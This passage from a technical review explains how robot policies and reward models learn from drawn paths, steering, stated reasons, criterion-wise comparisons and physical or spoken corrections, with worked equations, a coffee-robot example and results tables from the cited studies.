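$D$ is a second network's estimate of the probability that a movement came from a drawing. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a movement that looks drawn ($D = 0.9$) gets a penalty of 0.01, and one that doesn't ($D = 0.1$) gets a penalty of 0.23. Values of $\lambda$ from 0.005 to 0.1 worked about equally well, but performance dropped sharply at 0.5, evidently because keeping the policy too close to an imprecise drawing stops it from improving on the drawing.

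Policies trained this way reached about 96 per cent of the performance of the same method with demonstrations given by remote control, and did about 170 per cent better than reinforcement learning without any demonstrations. Each of the six main simulated tasks used only three pairs of drawings. On a real robot arm, a policy that imitated the drawings succeeded 60 per cent of the time at pressing a toaster's lever and 36 per cent of the time at picking up and placing bread. Reinforcement learning raised these rates to about 90 and 80 per cent.

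Despite the 96 per cent figure, a drawing contains less information than a physical demonstration. It doesn't show when to close the gripper or how hard to push. When Yu and colleagues compared imitation alone, without reinforcement learning, the drawings did worse than the demonstrations. The robot learned the missing details by trial and error, which took up to 30,000 interactions on the real tasks and was possible only because the researchers had set up an automatic test of success. For the coffee robot, such a test would have to detect a spill or a near miss with the laptop, so the researchers would again have to write the goal as a program.

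Novices also found it hard to draw paths from two angles. Mehta and colleagues tested their own version of this method in their user study, and participants' two lines often failed to match. In their simplified version of RT-Trajectory, participants had to enter the height of key points and were unsure what to enter. The researchers built both versions for comparison with their own system, so the results are better evidence about the interfaces than about how well the original systems can perform.

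Timing is as hard to draw as force. RT-Trajectory's colours show what fraction of the movement has passed, so they can distinguish a slow stretch from a fast one. But a five-second trip and the same trip slowed evenly to fifty seconds produce the same colours. The coffee robot's owner could draw a wide route around the laptop but would have to ask for a slow trip some other way. Longer tasks are also hard to draw because the photograph doesn't change as the person draws. Mehta and colleagues warn that someone drawing a task with several objects may lose track of which one the robot is holding.

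### Redirecting a trained policy

Many robot policies now take instructions in words and can already perform the movements a person wants, but they sometimes choose the wrong object or destination. A drawing could correct that choice on the spot, without new demonstrations, though some policies would need special training first.

MolmoAct, a robot model from the Allen Institute for AI, normally estimates the depth of the scene, plans a path of up to five points on the camera image, and then produces the movements (Lee, Duan and colleagues, 2025, *MolmoAct Action Reasoning Models that can Reason in Space*). A person who dislikes the planned path can draw a different one. To prepare the model for this, the researchers included 10.5 million training examples with the robot's future path drawn on the image. They found the path by asking a vision-language model to point to the gripper in every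 frame, which avoids having to measure the camera's position precisely.

In their test, the robot faced a clean bowl and a dirty one and received the ambiguous instruction "pick up the bowl". Once it had planned a path to one bowl, a person tried to redirect it to the other. A drawn path achieved 75 per cent, 33 percentage points more than new instructions in the participants' own words, with 15 trials per condition. The test put words at a disadvantage, because the researchers had further trained the model on 100 demonstrations labelled with one fixed instruction for each bowl, and the participants had to use different wording. With a drawn path, the model also produces movements directly from the marked image, without using its depth estimate.

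In *RoboPrompt*, Zou, Shi and colleagues (2026) left the original policy unchanged and trained a separate, much smaller model on 500 recordings of a robot moving around, labelled in hindsight as in RT-Trajectory. The smaller model turns a drawn path, a target point or a rough direction into a draft of the next movements, including the rotation and timing that the drawing lacks. The original policy then refines the draft.

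This works with policies that generate movements by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. Instead of pure noise, the policy starts from a mixture:

$$z = (1-\gamma)\,a + \gamma\,\epsilon$$

where $a$ is the draft and $\epsilon$ is noise. At $\gamma = 0$ the robot carries out the draft exactly, and at $\gamma = 1$ it ignores the person. RoboPrompt starts with a low value and raises it as the movement continues, so the person decides where the arm goes and the policy gradually takes over for the details. In practice, even a few noise-removing steps can pull the arm back to its habits. The researchers made the transition smoother by running the policy backwards from the draft and using some of the noise this produces in place of random noise.

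*Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies* (Gökmen, Topcu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that also leaves the policy's weights unchanged and needs only a target, not a path. The person sets the target by clicking on an object or pressing direction keys, or a vision-language model picks it. Before the task, the program learns 64 small changes to the policy's internal calculations. Training favours changes that each shift the movement in the same way in every scene, but in a different way from the other changes. The program also measures where each change sends the gripper. During the task, it combines the changes so that the predicted end of the movement is as close as possible to the target.

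The results for all three systems are:

| System and test | Retrains the policy? | Before | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct, choosing between bowls | yes, in advance | 42% (new wording) | 75% |
| RoboPrompt with π0.5, bread to a chosen place | no | 59.6% | 72–90% |
| RoboPrompt with Diffusion Policy, same task | no | 46.5% | 58–71% |
| RoboPrompt with FastWAM, same task | no | 46.2% | 52–62% |
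| Gökmen and colleagues, real arm | no | 32% | 79% |
| Gökmen and colleagues, 62 hard simulated tasks | no | 5.3% | 20.6% |
| Gökmen and colleagues, 120 simulated tasks | no | 26.4% | 33.1% |

The RoboPrompt figures measure progress through the task, with a separate result for each of three places to put the bread. That progress includes a good deal of human help, as people stepped in an average of 2.4 to 4.8 times per attempt. After a five-minute introduction, six first-time users made about as much progress as experienced ones, though they intervened more often.

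Each drawing applies to only one attempt, so Zou and colleagues also tested an optional step to spare users from redrawing the same correction. They retrained the policies on successful steered attempts, keeping only those that resembled expert demonstrations and did not take too long, because steered robots often hesitate or open and close the gripper repeatedly. After two or three rounds of retraining on putting bread in a toaster, the average number of interventions across three policies fell from 2.60 to 0.47, and success rates rose.

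The real-arm result from Gökmen and colleagues is the largest gain in the table. It comes from scenes where the unsteered robot often took the nearest object or another wrong one. In crowded scenes, the robot had trouble choosing the right object rather than picking it up. In one simulated scene, the policy reached for the wrong item in all 32 attempts, each with different random noise, but with steering it picked up the right one, a pack of butter, in 26. The simulated tests used the objects' exact positions, which a person's click would only approximate.

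Steering can also make a robot fail at tasks it would otherwise have done correctly. When the researchers changed only the wording of familiar instructions, π0.5 succeeded 96.4 per cent of the time without steering and 84.1 per cent with steering towards the correct target. A person who steps in only after seeing the robot go wrong would avoid some of these failures.

### Lines the robot cannot follow

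A person can draw a path that goes through a closed drawer or beyond the arm's reach. Even a sensible path is rarely exact, so the robot has to determine how closely to follow it. Gu and colleagues compared their policy with a conventional planner that makes the gripper follow the given path exactly. When the paths came from videos of a human hand and were rather wobbly, the planner picked up objects in 42 per cent of attempts, compared with at least 94 per cent for the policy, which could use its view of the object to correct the path. When a language model wrote precise paths for opening a drawer, the planner did better, succeeding in 71 per cent of attempts compared with the policy's 60 per cent.

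A learned policy can correct a line only with movements it knows. For the method of Gökmen and colleagues, this limit is exact. If $p(a)$ is the probability that the original policy produces movement $a$, the steered probability is

$$p_\alpha(a) = p(a)\, f_\alpha(a)$$

where $f_\alpha(a)$ is a finite number. A movement with zero probability therefore keeps zero probability, however clearly the person points. RoboPrompt can go further because its draft comes from a separate model, which may propose movements that the original policy would never produce. But going in the right direction is not enough to finish a task. With FastWAM, the robot moved in the requested direction after every single intervention, and progress still reached only 52 to 62 per cent.

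RT-Trajectory's freedom to correct a drawn line becomes a risk when the line is there to prevent an accident. The system follows a drawing as well as it can, but it can't distinguish the essential parts from the rest. Gu and colleagues suggest that future systems should let people mark areas where the robot must keep strictly to the path, for instance near fragile objects. Without such a mark, the coffee robot could cut the corner on its owner's careful detour around the laptop.

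## How do reasons and comments show what a person cares about?

A few words of explanation can show which part of a detour drawn around a laptop matters, or which difference decided a choice between two clips. The drawing and the choice don't show this on their own. People can also use words to ask for a particular change or to criticise a written answer, which the next two sections cover.

### One choice, several explanations

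Take clips A and B of the coffee robot again. Compared with B, clip A scores +1 for distance from the laptop, −1 for speed and +1 for steadiness. If the reward is a weighted sum of these three, with weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, the totals for the two clips differ by

$$R_A - R_B = w_1 - w_2 + w_3$$

When an owner who makes no mistakes picks A, the robot learns only that this sum is positive. The sum is 1 whether the owner cares only about the laptop, with weights of (1, 0, 0), cares only about spills, with (0, 0, 1), or only dislikes fast robots, with (0, −1, 0).

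Suppose clip C keeps further from the laptop than clip D but wobbles more, at the same speed. The difference is $w_1 - w_3$, so an owner who cares about the laptop picks C and an owner who cares about spills picks D. After the first pair alone, the robot can only guess which clip the owner will pick. If the owner had explained the first choice with "it stays clear of the laptop", the robot would have had evidence about $w_1$ and predicted C.

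A developer could also show the owner C and D and ask for a second choice, but only if such recordings exist. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough for toys. In every training pair, the large box is red and the small one is blue. A reward model can then fit every answer using colour alone, and may later score a small red box above a large blue one.

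The reason still does not show how large $w_1$ is compared with $w_3$. The owner mentioned the laptop, but might never accept a spill in exchange for a wider detour. The methods below differ largely in what they assume about the things a person did not mention.

### Turning comments into weights

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, treat each comment as a rough measurement of the person's weights. Their program extracts two things from it. One is the sentiment $\zeta$, a number that is positive for praise and negative for criticism. The other is a list $f$ of the features that the comment is about, which depends on the kind of comment:

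| Comment to the coffee robot | Features in $f$ |
|---|---|
| "Good job" | everything about the trip it has just made |
| "You should have gone round the back" | the features of that other route |
| "I don't like the cup near the laptop" | distance from the laptop |

The program assumes that the sentiment equals the total weight of those features, plus some random error:

$$\zeta \sim \mathcal{N}(f \cdot w,\ \sigma^2)$$

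It starts with every weight at 0 and a variance of 25, sets $\sigma^2$ to 1/2, and updates the weights after each comment by Bayes' rule. For the first comment, this gives

$$\hat{w} = \frac{25\,\zeta}{25\,(f \cdot f) + 0.5}\; f$$

Suppose the owner praises clip A's distance from the laptop with a sentiment of 15. The weight for distance rises to 14.7 and the others stay at 0. If the owner writes only "Good job", with the same sentiment, the program spreads $f$ equally over distance, slowness and steadiness, and all three weights rise to 14.2. General praise, like an unexplained choice, therefore doesn't show which of the three the owner cares about.

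The researchers tested this in a two-player game. One player, the learner, had eight seconds per round to steer a robot that collected coloured shapes, but could not see which shapes earned or lost points. The other player, the teacher, could see the points and sent comments after each round. In the first experiment, 104 pairs played ten rounds each. Teachers tended to start by describing good and bad shapes, then switched to simple praise as the learner improved.

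Another 148 people then each taught one of three programs. The "literal" program used the rule above. The "pragmatic" program added two assumptions about how people talk. It counted a bare mention such as "pink circles" as praise, and after each comment it lowered the weights of every feature the comment left out. The third program was a small neural network trained on the human games to predict the weights directly from the words and the robot's behaviour.

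On average, the literal program earned 34.7 per cent of the highest possible score, the network 35.0 per cent and the pragmatic program 42.8 per cent. Human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their score after each round, earned 44.3 per cent. The pragmatic program's simple assumptions about conversation therefore brought it close to human performance. These assumptions helped most with comments that described features. When the researchers replayed only those comments from the human games, the pragmatic program scored 58 per cent and the literal program 41 per cent.

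Lowering the weight of everything unmentioned suits a game in which a few kinds of shape matter. It could be harmful in the coffee robot, because each complaint about the laptop would also lower the weight the robot gives to avoiding spills. Sumers and colleagues also didn't test a program that learned from choices, so their experiment shows that a program can learn a reward from comments, but not that it learns better from comments than from comparisons.

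### What a cooperative teacher leaves unsaid

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, did make that comparison, and they drew a narrower conclusion from what people leave out. Their system asks which of two options the person prefers, which one is better on each feature, and which features decided the choice. The answers to the first two questions go into a joint penalty:

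$$L = (1 - \beta)\,L_{\text{options}} + \beta\,L_{\text{features}}$$

Both parts use the Bradley-Terry formula, the first on the total rewards of the two options and the second on the reward for one feature at a time. A $\beta$ of 0.5 worked best.

The answer to the third question creates extra training data. If the owner picks clip A and mentions only the distance, the program swaps the speeds of the two clips, then their steadiness, then both, and each time keeps the owner's verdict. One answer becomes four, and training pushes the weights to satisfy all of them:

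$$w_1 - w_2 + w_3 > 0 \qquad w_1 + w_2 + w_3 > 0$$
$$w_1 - w_2 - w_3 > 0 \qquad w_1 + w_2 - w_3 > 0$$

The four conditions all hold only if $w_1 > |w_2| + |w_3|$, so the program has turned a remark about the laptop into a rule that distance outweighs speed and steadiness combined. The rule is right if the owner left out speed and steadiness because they matter little, but wrong if the owner didn't think of steadiness because neither clip came close to a spill. Peng and colleagues reduce this risk by swapping only values that occurred in the pair, so they do not assume that the person would be equally indifferent to a full cup tipping over.

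In a simulated mushroom hunt, each mushroom had six features, such as colour and smell, and a program answered every question perfectly. The full method needed fewer pairs than learning from choices alone to assign a high probability to the best mushroom. The advantage was largest when only one feature mattered, because swapping the other five can turn one answer into as many as 32. For a flight-booking task, the researchers used descriptions people had written in an earlier study, and the language model GPT-4 converted each one into a list of relevant features. The method again learned faster than one using choices alone, although some descriptions were messy.

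Thirty-six people then answered questions about mushrooms, 12 for each type of question. Reward models trained on the full set of answers again did best. Participants who also described their reasons did not take significantly longer than those who only chose, though a moderate difference could easily go undetected in groups of 12.

The method needs a complete list of features in advance, so a remark about the cat would again be lost. It also assumes that the reward is a sum with one term per feature.

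### Tying the choice to the reason

Hwang and colleagues remove the need for a list. In their method, called ReCouPLe, a ready-made language encoder turns the reason into a vector $\psi$, a list of numbers that serves as a direction in an abstract space. A second network, which learns from the preference data, turns the clip into a vector $\phi$ in the same space. The program splits $\phi$ into a part that lies along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

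$$\phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\lVert \psi \rVert^2}\,\psi \qquad\qquad \phi_\perp = \phi - \phi_\parallel$$

The clip's reward splits into $r_\parallel$ and $r_\perp$ accordingly. If the person preferred A, the main terms of the penalty are

$$-\ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_\parallel(A) - r_\parallel(B))}} \; + \; \lambda\,\big(r_\perp(A) - r_\perp(B)\big)^2$$

The first term makes the stated reason account for the choice, and the second keeps anything else from accounting for it. Another term keeps $r_\parallel$ from becoming the whole reward, because other things may matter for the task even if they didn't determine this choice.

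Suppose the laptop part of the reward is 2.4 for A and 0.8 for B, and the rest is 1.2 for A and 2.4 for B. The totals are 3.6 and 3.2. Training an ordinary reward model would widen that gap using any difference between the clips, including the patch of sunlight. Here, the penalty on the laptop part is only 0.18, while the squared gap in the rest is 1.44 before multiplying by $\lambda$. Training therefore mainly equalizes the two clips' rewards for everything the owner didn't mention. A looser version only requires the part of the reward named in the reason to account for more of the gap than the rest does.

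To test this, the researchers trained reward models on data with a misleading pattern and then reversed the pattern. In one set of simulated tasks, an arm had to handle the larger of two cubes, whose colour was always the same within a task. In another, the preferred clips had one background colour and the rejected clips a different one. The table shows how often each reward model then picked the better clip, where guessing would give 50 per cent:

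| Test after training | Choices only | Strict version | Looser version |
|---|---|---|---|
| picking up a cube, colours swapped | 60% | 82% | 63% |
| the same, from camera images | 17% | 71% | 43% |
| pushing a puck, backgrounds swapped | 37% | 71% | 79% |
| pushing it past a wall, backgrounds swapped | 23% | 76% | 90% |
| a new task, with no preferences for it | 55% | 66% | 63% |

The 17 per cent is much worse than guessing, because that model had learned to look for a colour. The strict version works best when one reason explains every choice, and the looser one tends to do better when reasons vary. But when the researchers trained on four cube tasks together, the model trained on choices alone did slightly better than both at pulling a cube.

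Adding reasons helped more than adding choices. On the cube-lifting test, the strict version reached 73 per cent with 200 pairs per task, while choices alone reached 69 per cent with 2,000. The strict version reached 78 per cent when only a quarter of the pairs came with a reason. But the comparison puts choices at a disadvantage, because the data for each task included no pair that separated size from colour. One pair with a large blue cube and a small red one might have revealed the mistake without a stated reason.

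The cube tests are also weaker evidence about language than they appear. Every pair came with the same reason, "the cube is larger", and the program had to learn from the pairs what the phrase referred to. In a single task where the larger cube is always red, it could just as well refer to redness. The program could learn that it referred to size because the larger cube was red in one training task and blue in another, with the same phrase in both. A meaningless phrase might have worked nearly as well if the researchers had used it as consistently. The background tests, which used four or five reasons per task, are better evidence that the content of the words helps.

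A program supplied every choice and reason in these experiments, based on the true reward. For *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, people compared 350 pairs of clips of a simulated off-road robot and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" and "smoothness". The reward model learned to predict the ticked reasons as well as the choice, through an extra penalty:

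$$L = L_{\text{choice}} + 0.2\,L_{\text{reason}} + \beta\,L_{\text{smooth}}$$

The last term has nothing to do with reasons. It penalises large rewards and sudden changes from one step to the next. Policies then trained on the task's built-in reward plus a small share of the learned one. With that share at 0.2, the results were:

| Reward model trained on | Reached the goal safely | Preferred by annotators in a blind test |
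|---|---|---|
| choices | 65% | 23% |
| choices and reasons | 68% | 67% |
| choices, with smoothing | 82% | 82% |
| choices and reasons, with smoothing | 73% | 80% |

Reasons clearly outperformed plain choices in the blind test, but smoothing did at least as well and took none of the annotators' time. Combining the two, with a share of 0.1, reached the goal slightly more often than smoothing alone. Some of the apparent value of reasons may therefore come from stabilising a reward model that has too little data, which a developer can do without collecting reasons. Hwang and colleagues found something similar with a method adapted from Peng and colleagues. Adding the reason as a side task, without splitting the reward, raised accuracy on the cube-lifting test only from 60 to 62 per cent.

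### Letting people name the criteria

An owner who watches clips A and B could also judge them separately on each point: A is better for the laptop, B is faster, A is steadier. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, built a method around such answers. Annotators watch two full recordings, name the criteria that seem relevant, and pick the better recording on each one. A vision-language model takes in a recording $\tau$ and the name of a criterion $l$, and learns to give a score $r(\tau \mid l)$. For a pair with $K$ criteria, the penalty is

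$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(\tau_k^+ \mid l_k)\, -\, r(\tau_k^- \mid l_k))}}$$

where $\tau_k^+$ is the recording that the annotator preferred on criterion $l_k$ and $\tau_k^-$ is the other one. This is the Bradley-Terry penalty again, once per criterion. Five criteria can yield up to five bits from one viewing, and their names carry further information about what matters to the person. The program doesn't have to guess about features that the annotator has judged explicitly.

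The scores are kept separate rather than added up. The policy learns to imitate every recording, good or bad, from an instruction that includes the recording's scores, for example "speed: 0.5, hygiene: −2.1". Once the policy has learned how behaviour varies with the scores, a person asks it for high scores. The process can repeat with new recordings from the improved policy.

Torne and colleagues tried this on a real robot arm, with 20 attempts per task and method:

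| Task | Separate criteria | One overall choice, about as many answers | Imitation of demonstrations and successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| setting a table | 94% | 77% | 65% |
| putting toast on a plate | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| folding shorts | 55% | 30% | 25% |
| putting a cube in a requested bowl | 81% | 19% | 29% |
| average | 75% | 34% | 37% |

The headline gain of 38 percentage points (75 versus 37) is relative to imitation. Compared with overall choices, the method gains 41 points. That baseline is demanding because, for toast, annotators gave 1,492 overall choices, each on a pair of recordings, while the new method used 295 pairs with about five answers each. Answers on separate criteria were also about 1.85 times faster, according to Torne and colleagues, because people watched the recordings once and then answered several questions.

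The bowl task inflates the average. It tests whether a user can request one of three bowls, but a single overall score cannot represent that request, so the baseline could do little better than chance. Without that task, the gain is still large, at 33 points over imitation and 34 over overall choices.

The criteria were "freeform" only in the toast task, where annotators wrote their own; the researchers fixed them in advance for the other three tasks. For toast, people used 41 different labels, which fell into six topics, and the final policy used five criteria. The gain on that task was as large as the average, so letting people choose their own words at least did no harm.

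Scoring each criterion separately helped in one of two simulated tasks, neither of which used language. In the first task, a robot had to put two objects into the right containers in order. It succeeded 84 per cent of the time when trained on separate scores and 79 per cent when trained on the same number of overall choices, a difference within the margin of error. In the second, the training data showed fast movements to a left-hand peg but only slow ones to the right-hand peg. The policy trained on separate scores for speed and destination learned to reach the right-hand peg in about 253 steps, compared with about 392 for the policy trained on overall choices.

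With this method, the coffee robot's owner could finally mention the cat, by adding "doesn't pass over the cat" as a criterion. But the answers don't show whether the cat matters more than speed. Someone still has to decide which scores to ask for when the criteria conflict, and Torne and colleagues leave choosing those scores automatically to future work.

### When people misjudge their own reasons

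A reason can mislead the robot if the person names the wrong concern or if the software misunderstands the right one. Both errors reduce the information in the same way. Suppose again that the owner cares about exactly one of four measurements, and that the robot ends up with the right one with probability $p$. If errors fall evenly on the other three, the reason provides

$$2 + p \log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2 \frac{1-p}{3}$$

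bits, compared here with a button press that is right equally often and splits the four concerns in half:

| Chance of being right | Stated reason | Button press |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| 90% | 1.37 | 0.53 |
| 80% | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0.21 | 0 |

Reasons can be useful even when they are quite often wrong, if the learner allows for the errors. The strict version of ReCouPLe doesn't allow for them, because it treats every stated reason as the whole explanation.

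There is evidence that people get their reasons wrong. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a classic experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position as a reason.

Wu then tested the kind of comparison used to train chatbots. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI-written answers and explained some of their choices. On four occasions, the explanation page secretly swapped in the answer they had rejected. They failed to notice 91 per cent of the swaps, and their explanations for the swapped answers were as long as those for their real choices. One participant had picked an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. The participant was then shown the other answer, which called Lucifer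 itself a planet, and praised it as accurate.

So a fluent explanation is poor evidence that the person had that reason when choosing. But the experiment also casts doubt on choices given without reasons. The participants agreed with the existing labels for these pairs only 56 per cent of the time, which suggests that many preferences were weak to begin with. Some explanations for swapped answers also fitted the original choice, so those participants evidently remembered some of what they had liked.

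*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) found much better self-knowledge. Participants made 100 choices between homes or films that differed in nine listed attributes, then rated how much each attribute had mattered. The researchers fitted weights to the choices, and these correlated with the ratings at an average of 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Other people who saw all of a participant's choices judged the weights less accurately than the participant did, so the ratings weren't just inferences from behaviour.

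*Parental rights or parental wrongs* puts the typical correlation in earlier studies lower, at 0.40 to 0.70. Morris and colleagues argue that older work underestimated people by assuming that everyone weighs all the attributes. In their data only 40 per cent did, and the rest took shortcuts such as looking at a single attribute.

The nine ratings contained between 72 and 81 per cent of the information about the fitted weights, which the researchers needed 100 choices to estimate. This is a strong argument for asking people directly. However, the participants gave their ratings after making the choices, so practice may have helped them, and they had the relevant attributes in front of them. People seem to report well on factors they have consciously considered and badly on influences they never noticed, such as the position of a pair of stockings.

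Most of the reward-learning experiments above can't settle this question, because the reasons in them were correct by design. Sumers and colleagues told their teachers what each shape was worth, Peng and colleagues gave participants a formula for tastiness, and Hwang and colleagues generated the reasons from the true reward. Torne and colleagues, by contrast, used people's own judgements, and for the toast task the annotators named their criteria before comparing the recordings. Wu recommends stating criteria before choosing, since people can't then invent them afterwards to justify the choice.

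### When the software misreads the words

The small network in the shape-collecting game made errors on negative descriptions, such as a remark that a colour is bad. These were rare in its training data. Such an error is worse than missing the comment, because the network can treat a warning as a recommendation.

Larger language models should make such errors less often because they were trained on far more text. Hwang and colleagues replaced the sentence "the cube is larger" with 16 paraphrases per task, including "smaller cube is not picked". The strict version's accuracy on the cube-lifting test rose from 82 to 87 per cent, which shows that varied wording does no harm. But all the paraphrases gave the same reason, so the experiment did not test whether the encoder can distinguish reasons that sound alike, such as "it kept away from the laptop" and "it kept the laptop from getting wet".

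Peng and colleagues gave the language model, GPT-4, the easier task of only listing which features a description mentioned. They used the preferences to determine whether more or less of each feature was better. This avoids mistaking a complaint for praise, but GPT-4 could still pick the wrong feature.

The person's later choices can expose such a mistake. Suppose the software links "it stays clear of the laptop" to speed. Clip A was slower, so the software would infer that the owner wants slow deliveries, and nothing in the first pair contradicts that. If the owner then picks C over D and gives the same reason, speed can't be the explanation, because it is the same in both clips.

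## How does an agent learn from being corrected?

When the coffee robot's arm heads for the laptop, its owner can push the arm aside or call out "farther from the laptop". The robot learns from either correction that its path is wrong, as it would from a bad rating, but it also learns which way to change the path. A correction can even point to a path that nobody has recorded, whereas a person comparing two clips can only choose between the paths shown.

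An agent learns from a correction by changing something that lasts, such as its estimate of the reward, its policy or a set of notes that it consults before later tasks. If a robot moves its arm 20 centimetres outwards when its owner pushes it, but takes the old path on the next trip, it has obeyed the correction without learning from it, and the owner will have to push every time.

### A push as evidence about the reward

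A push lasts only a moment, so the software first works out what it implies for the rest of the trip. It bends the planned path smoothly through the point to which the person moved the arm, then assumes that the person prefers the bent path. Andrea Bajcsy and others introduced this approach in 2017, and Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, in *QuickLAP* (2026), build on it. The probability of a correction is roughly

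$$P(\xi_H \mid \xi_R, \theta) \approx e^{\,\theta \cdot \Delta\Phi \,-\, \lambda \lVert \xi_H - \xi_R \rVert^2}$$

where $\xi_R$ is the planned path, $\xi_H$ is the corrected path and $\theta$ holds the person's weights. $\Delta\Phi$ lists how much the correction changed each measurement, such as the distance from the laptop, over the whole path. The term with $\lambda$ accounts for effort, since people don't push hard for a small improvement. The robot then updates its estimate of the weights:

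$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}} = \hat\theta + \Sigma\, \Delta\Phi$$

A push raises the weight of each feature it increased and lowers the weight of each feature it decreased. $\Sigma$ controls how far one push can move the weights.

A correction can be ambiguous. Suppose the owner is sitting at the desk and pushes the arm away from the laptop. The new path is 2 units farther from the laptop but 1 unit closer to the owner. With $\Sigma = 1$, the weight for distance from the laptop rises by 2 and the weight for distance from people falls by 1, so the robot learns to avoid laptops but also to carry hot coffee closer to people.

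A later push can repair the mistake. If the owner is now on the other side of the desk, the same push might add 1 unit of distance from them, and the two changes to the weight on that distance cancel out. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) addresses tasks with several pushes, where the robot has to infer the weights from the whole sequence. But pushes in the same scene often have the same side effect, and then more of them can make the mistake worse.

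### Using words to interpret a push

QuickLAP lets the person talk while pushing. A language model receives the comment, the effect of the push on each measurement, the current weights and a description of the scene. For each measurement, it returns three things: whether the comment concerns it, a suggested change in its weight ($\mu_i$), and how confident the model is in that suggestion. The update for measurement $i$ is

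$$\hat\theta_i^{\text{new}} = \hat\theta_i + \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\Lambda_i\sigma_i^2 + 1}\,\Delta\Phi_i + \frac{1}{\Lambda_i\sigma_i^2 + 1}\,\mu_i$$

$\Lambda_i$ is large for measurements that the comment doesn't concern, so their weights barely change. When the language model is confident, $\sigma_i^2$ is small, and the update depends more on the comment and less on the push.

Take the same push again, with $\Lambda = 1$ for measurements that the comment concerns. For "Stay away from the laptop", suppose the model confidently suggests raising the laptop weight by 1.5 ($\sigma^2 = 0.1$). The push then counts for 0.09 of its full effect and the words for 0.91. For a vague "Stay away!", suppose it suggests 0.5 for both the laptop and the person, with little confidence ($\sigma^2 = 2$). The push now counts for 0.67 and the words for 0.33. The weights change as follows:

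| What the owner does | Distance from laptop | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|
| pushes in silence | +2 | −1 |
| pushes and says "Stay away!" | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| pushes and says "Stay away from the laptop" | +1.5 | about 0 |

Even the vague comment halves the unwanted change, and the precise one removes nearly all of it.

Abi Nader and colleagues tested the method on a simulated arm that had to avoid a block and in a driving simulator with cones and puddles. They also tested it with 15 non-experts, who used a real steering wheel to correct a simulated car. In the simulations, they measured error as the squared difference between the learned and true weights, after rescaling both. For the 15 people, they measured it by comparing the car's learned behaviour with the ideal.

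| Test | Push only | Push and words | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| simulated arm | 0.102 | 0.044 | 56% |
| simulated driving, one cone and one puddle | 0.594 | 0.076 | 87% |
| driving with 15 people | 0.58 | 0.46 | 21% |

The paper's main claim is a reduction of over 70 per cent. The reduction was larger than that in the simulated driving scene, but the benefit was much smaller with real people. Real participants said things like "move to the right lane", which doesn't correspond neatly to one measurement as simulated comments such as "Steer clear of the cone" did.

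The same difference appeared in a version that updated the weights from the words alone, although its language model still received information about what the push had done. This version was about as accurate as the full method in simulation, but with the 15 people its error was 0.57, hardly better than push-only learning. One participant said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle, and the full method avoided a large wrong update by balancing the two signals. Another said "coin" instead of "cone", and the language model interpreted the word correctly because the scene contained a cone. Participants found the full method easier to understand than push-only learning, but not significantly easier to use.

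Push-only learning and QuickLAP both need a complete list of measurements in advance, so neither could learn about the cat.

### Comments on a finished recording

An owner can also correct a robot after it has finished moving, when it is too late to push its arm, by watching the recording and saying "farther from the laptop". *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that learns from such comments. The person watches one recording at a time, whereas a pairwise comparison requires watching two.

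The software first has to learn what the comments mean. Its training data consists of pairs of trajectories, each with a sentence describing how the second differs from the first. These sentences express no preference: "move faster" is correct whenever the second trajectory is faster, even if nobody wants a faster robot. One network turns each trajectory into a vector $\phi$, and a language model turns each sentence into a vector $\psi$ in the same space. For every pair, training raises

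$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\psi \cdot (\phi_B - \phi_A)}}$$

which is large when the sentence points in the same direction as the step from trajectory A to trajectory B. On unseen examples from two simulated tasks, the direction was broadly right 85 and 83 per cent of the time.

Suppose the space has two dimensions, distance from the laptop and slowness. The current trajectory is at (0.2, 0.3), and "farther from the laptop" is the vector (1, 0). The program searches its stored trajectories for one that lies in that direction from the current one. A trajectory at (0.7, 0.3) fits perfectly, because only the distance has changed. One at (0.5, 0.7) fits less well, because it is also much slower. The robot shows the better match, and the owner comments again.

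This improves one trajectory at a time but keeps no record of earlier comments. In simulation, trajectories improved steadily over 15 rounds but did not reach the best one, because the program could cycle among several good ones.

To learn something lasting, the program also fits a reward model to all the comments so far. It adds the comment's vector to the trajectory's and treats the result, $\phi + \psi$, as an imaginary improved trajectory. The reward model should score this above the original. It should also score it above the imaginary trajectories that other comments, $\psi'$, would have produced, because the person could have made those comments and didn't. With $P$ as the Bradley-Terry probability, the penalty for one comment is

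$$-\ln P(\phi + \psi \succ \phi) \;-\; \delta\,\overline{\ln P(\phi + \psi \succ \phi + \psi')}$$

where the bar means an average over several unused comments and $\delta$ sets their influence.

If the reward is a weighted sum of the two dimensions, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the first term favours $w_1 > 0$. When the unused comment is "slower", the second term favours $w_1 > w_2$. In simulation, the two terms together worked better than either alone. But the second inference can be wrong because it relies on what the person left unsaid. For instance, they may not have said "slower" because the robot was already slow enough.

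The program can also choose which recording to show next by expected information gain, the same measure that can rank pairs of clips. If half of the plausible rewards would lead the person to say "farther from the laptop" and the other half "slower", the comment will distinguish between the two halves. A recording with many equally bad faults is less useful because the person could reasonably mention any of them.

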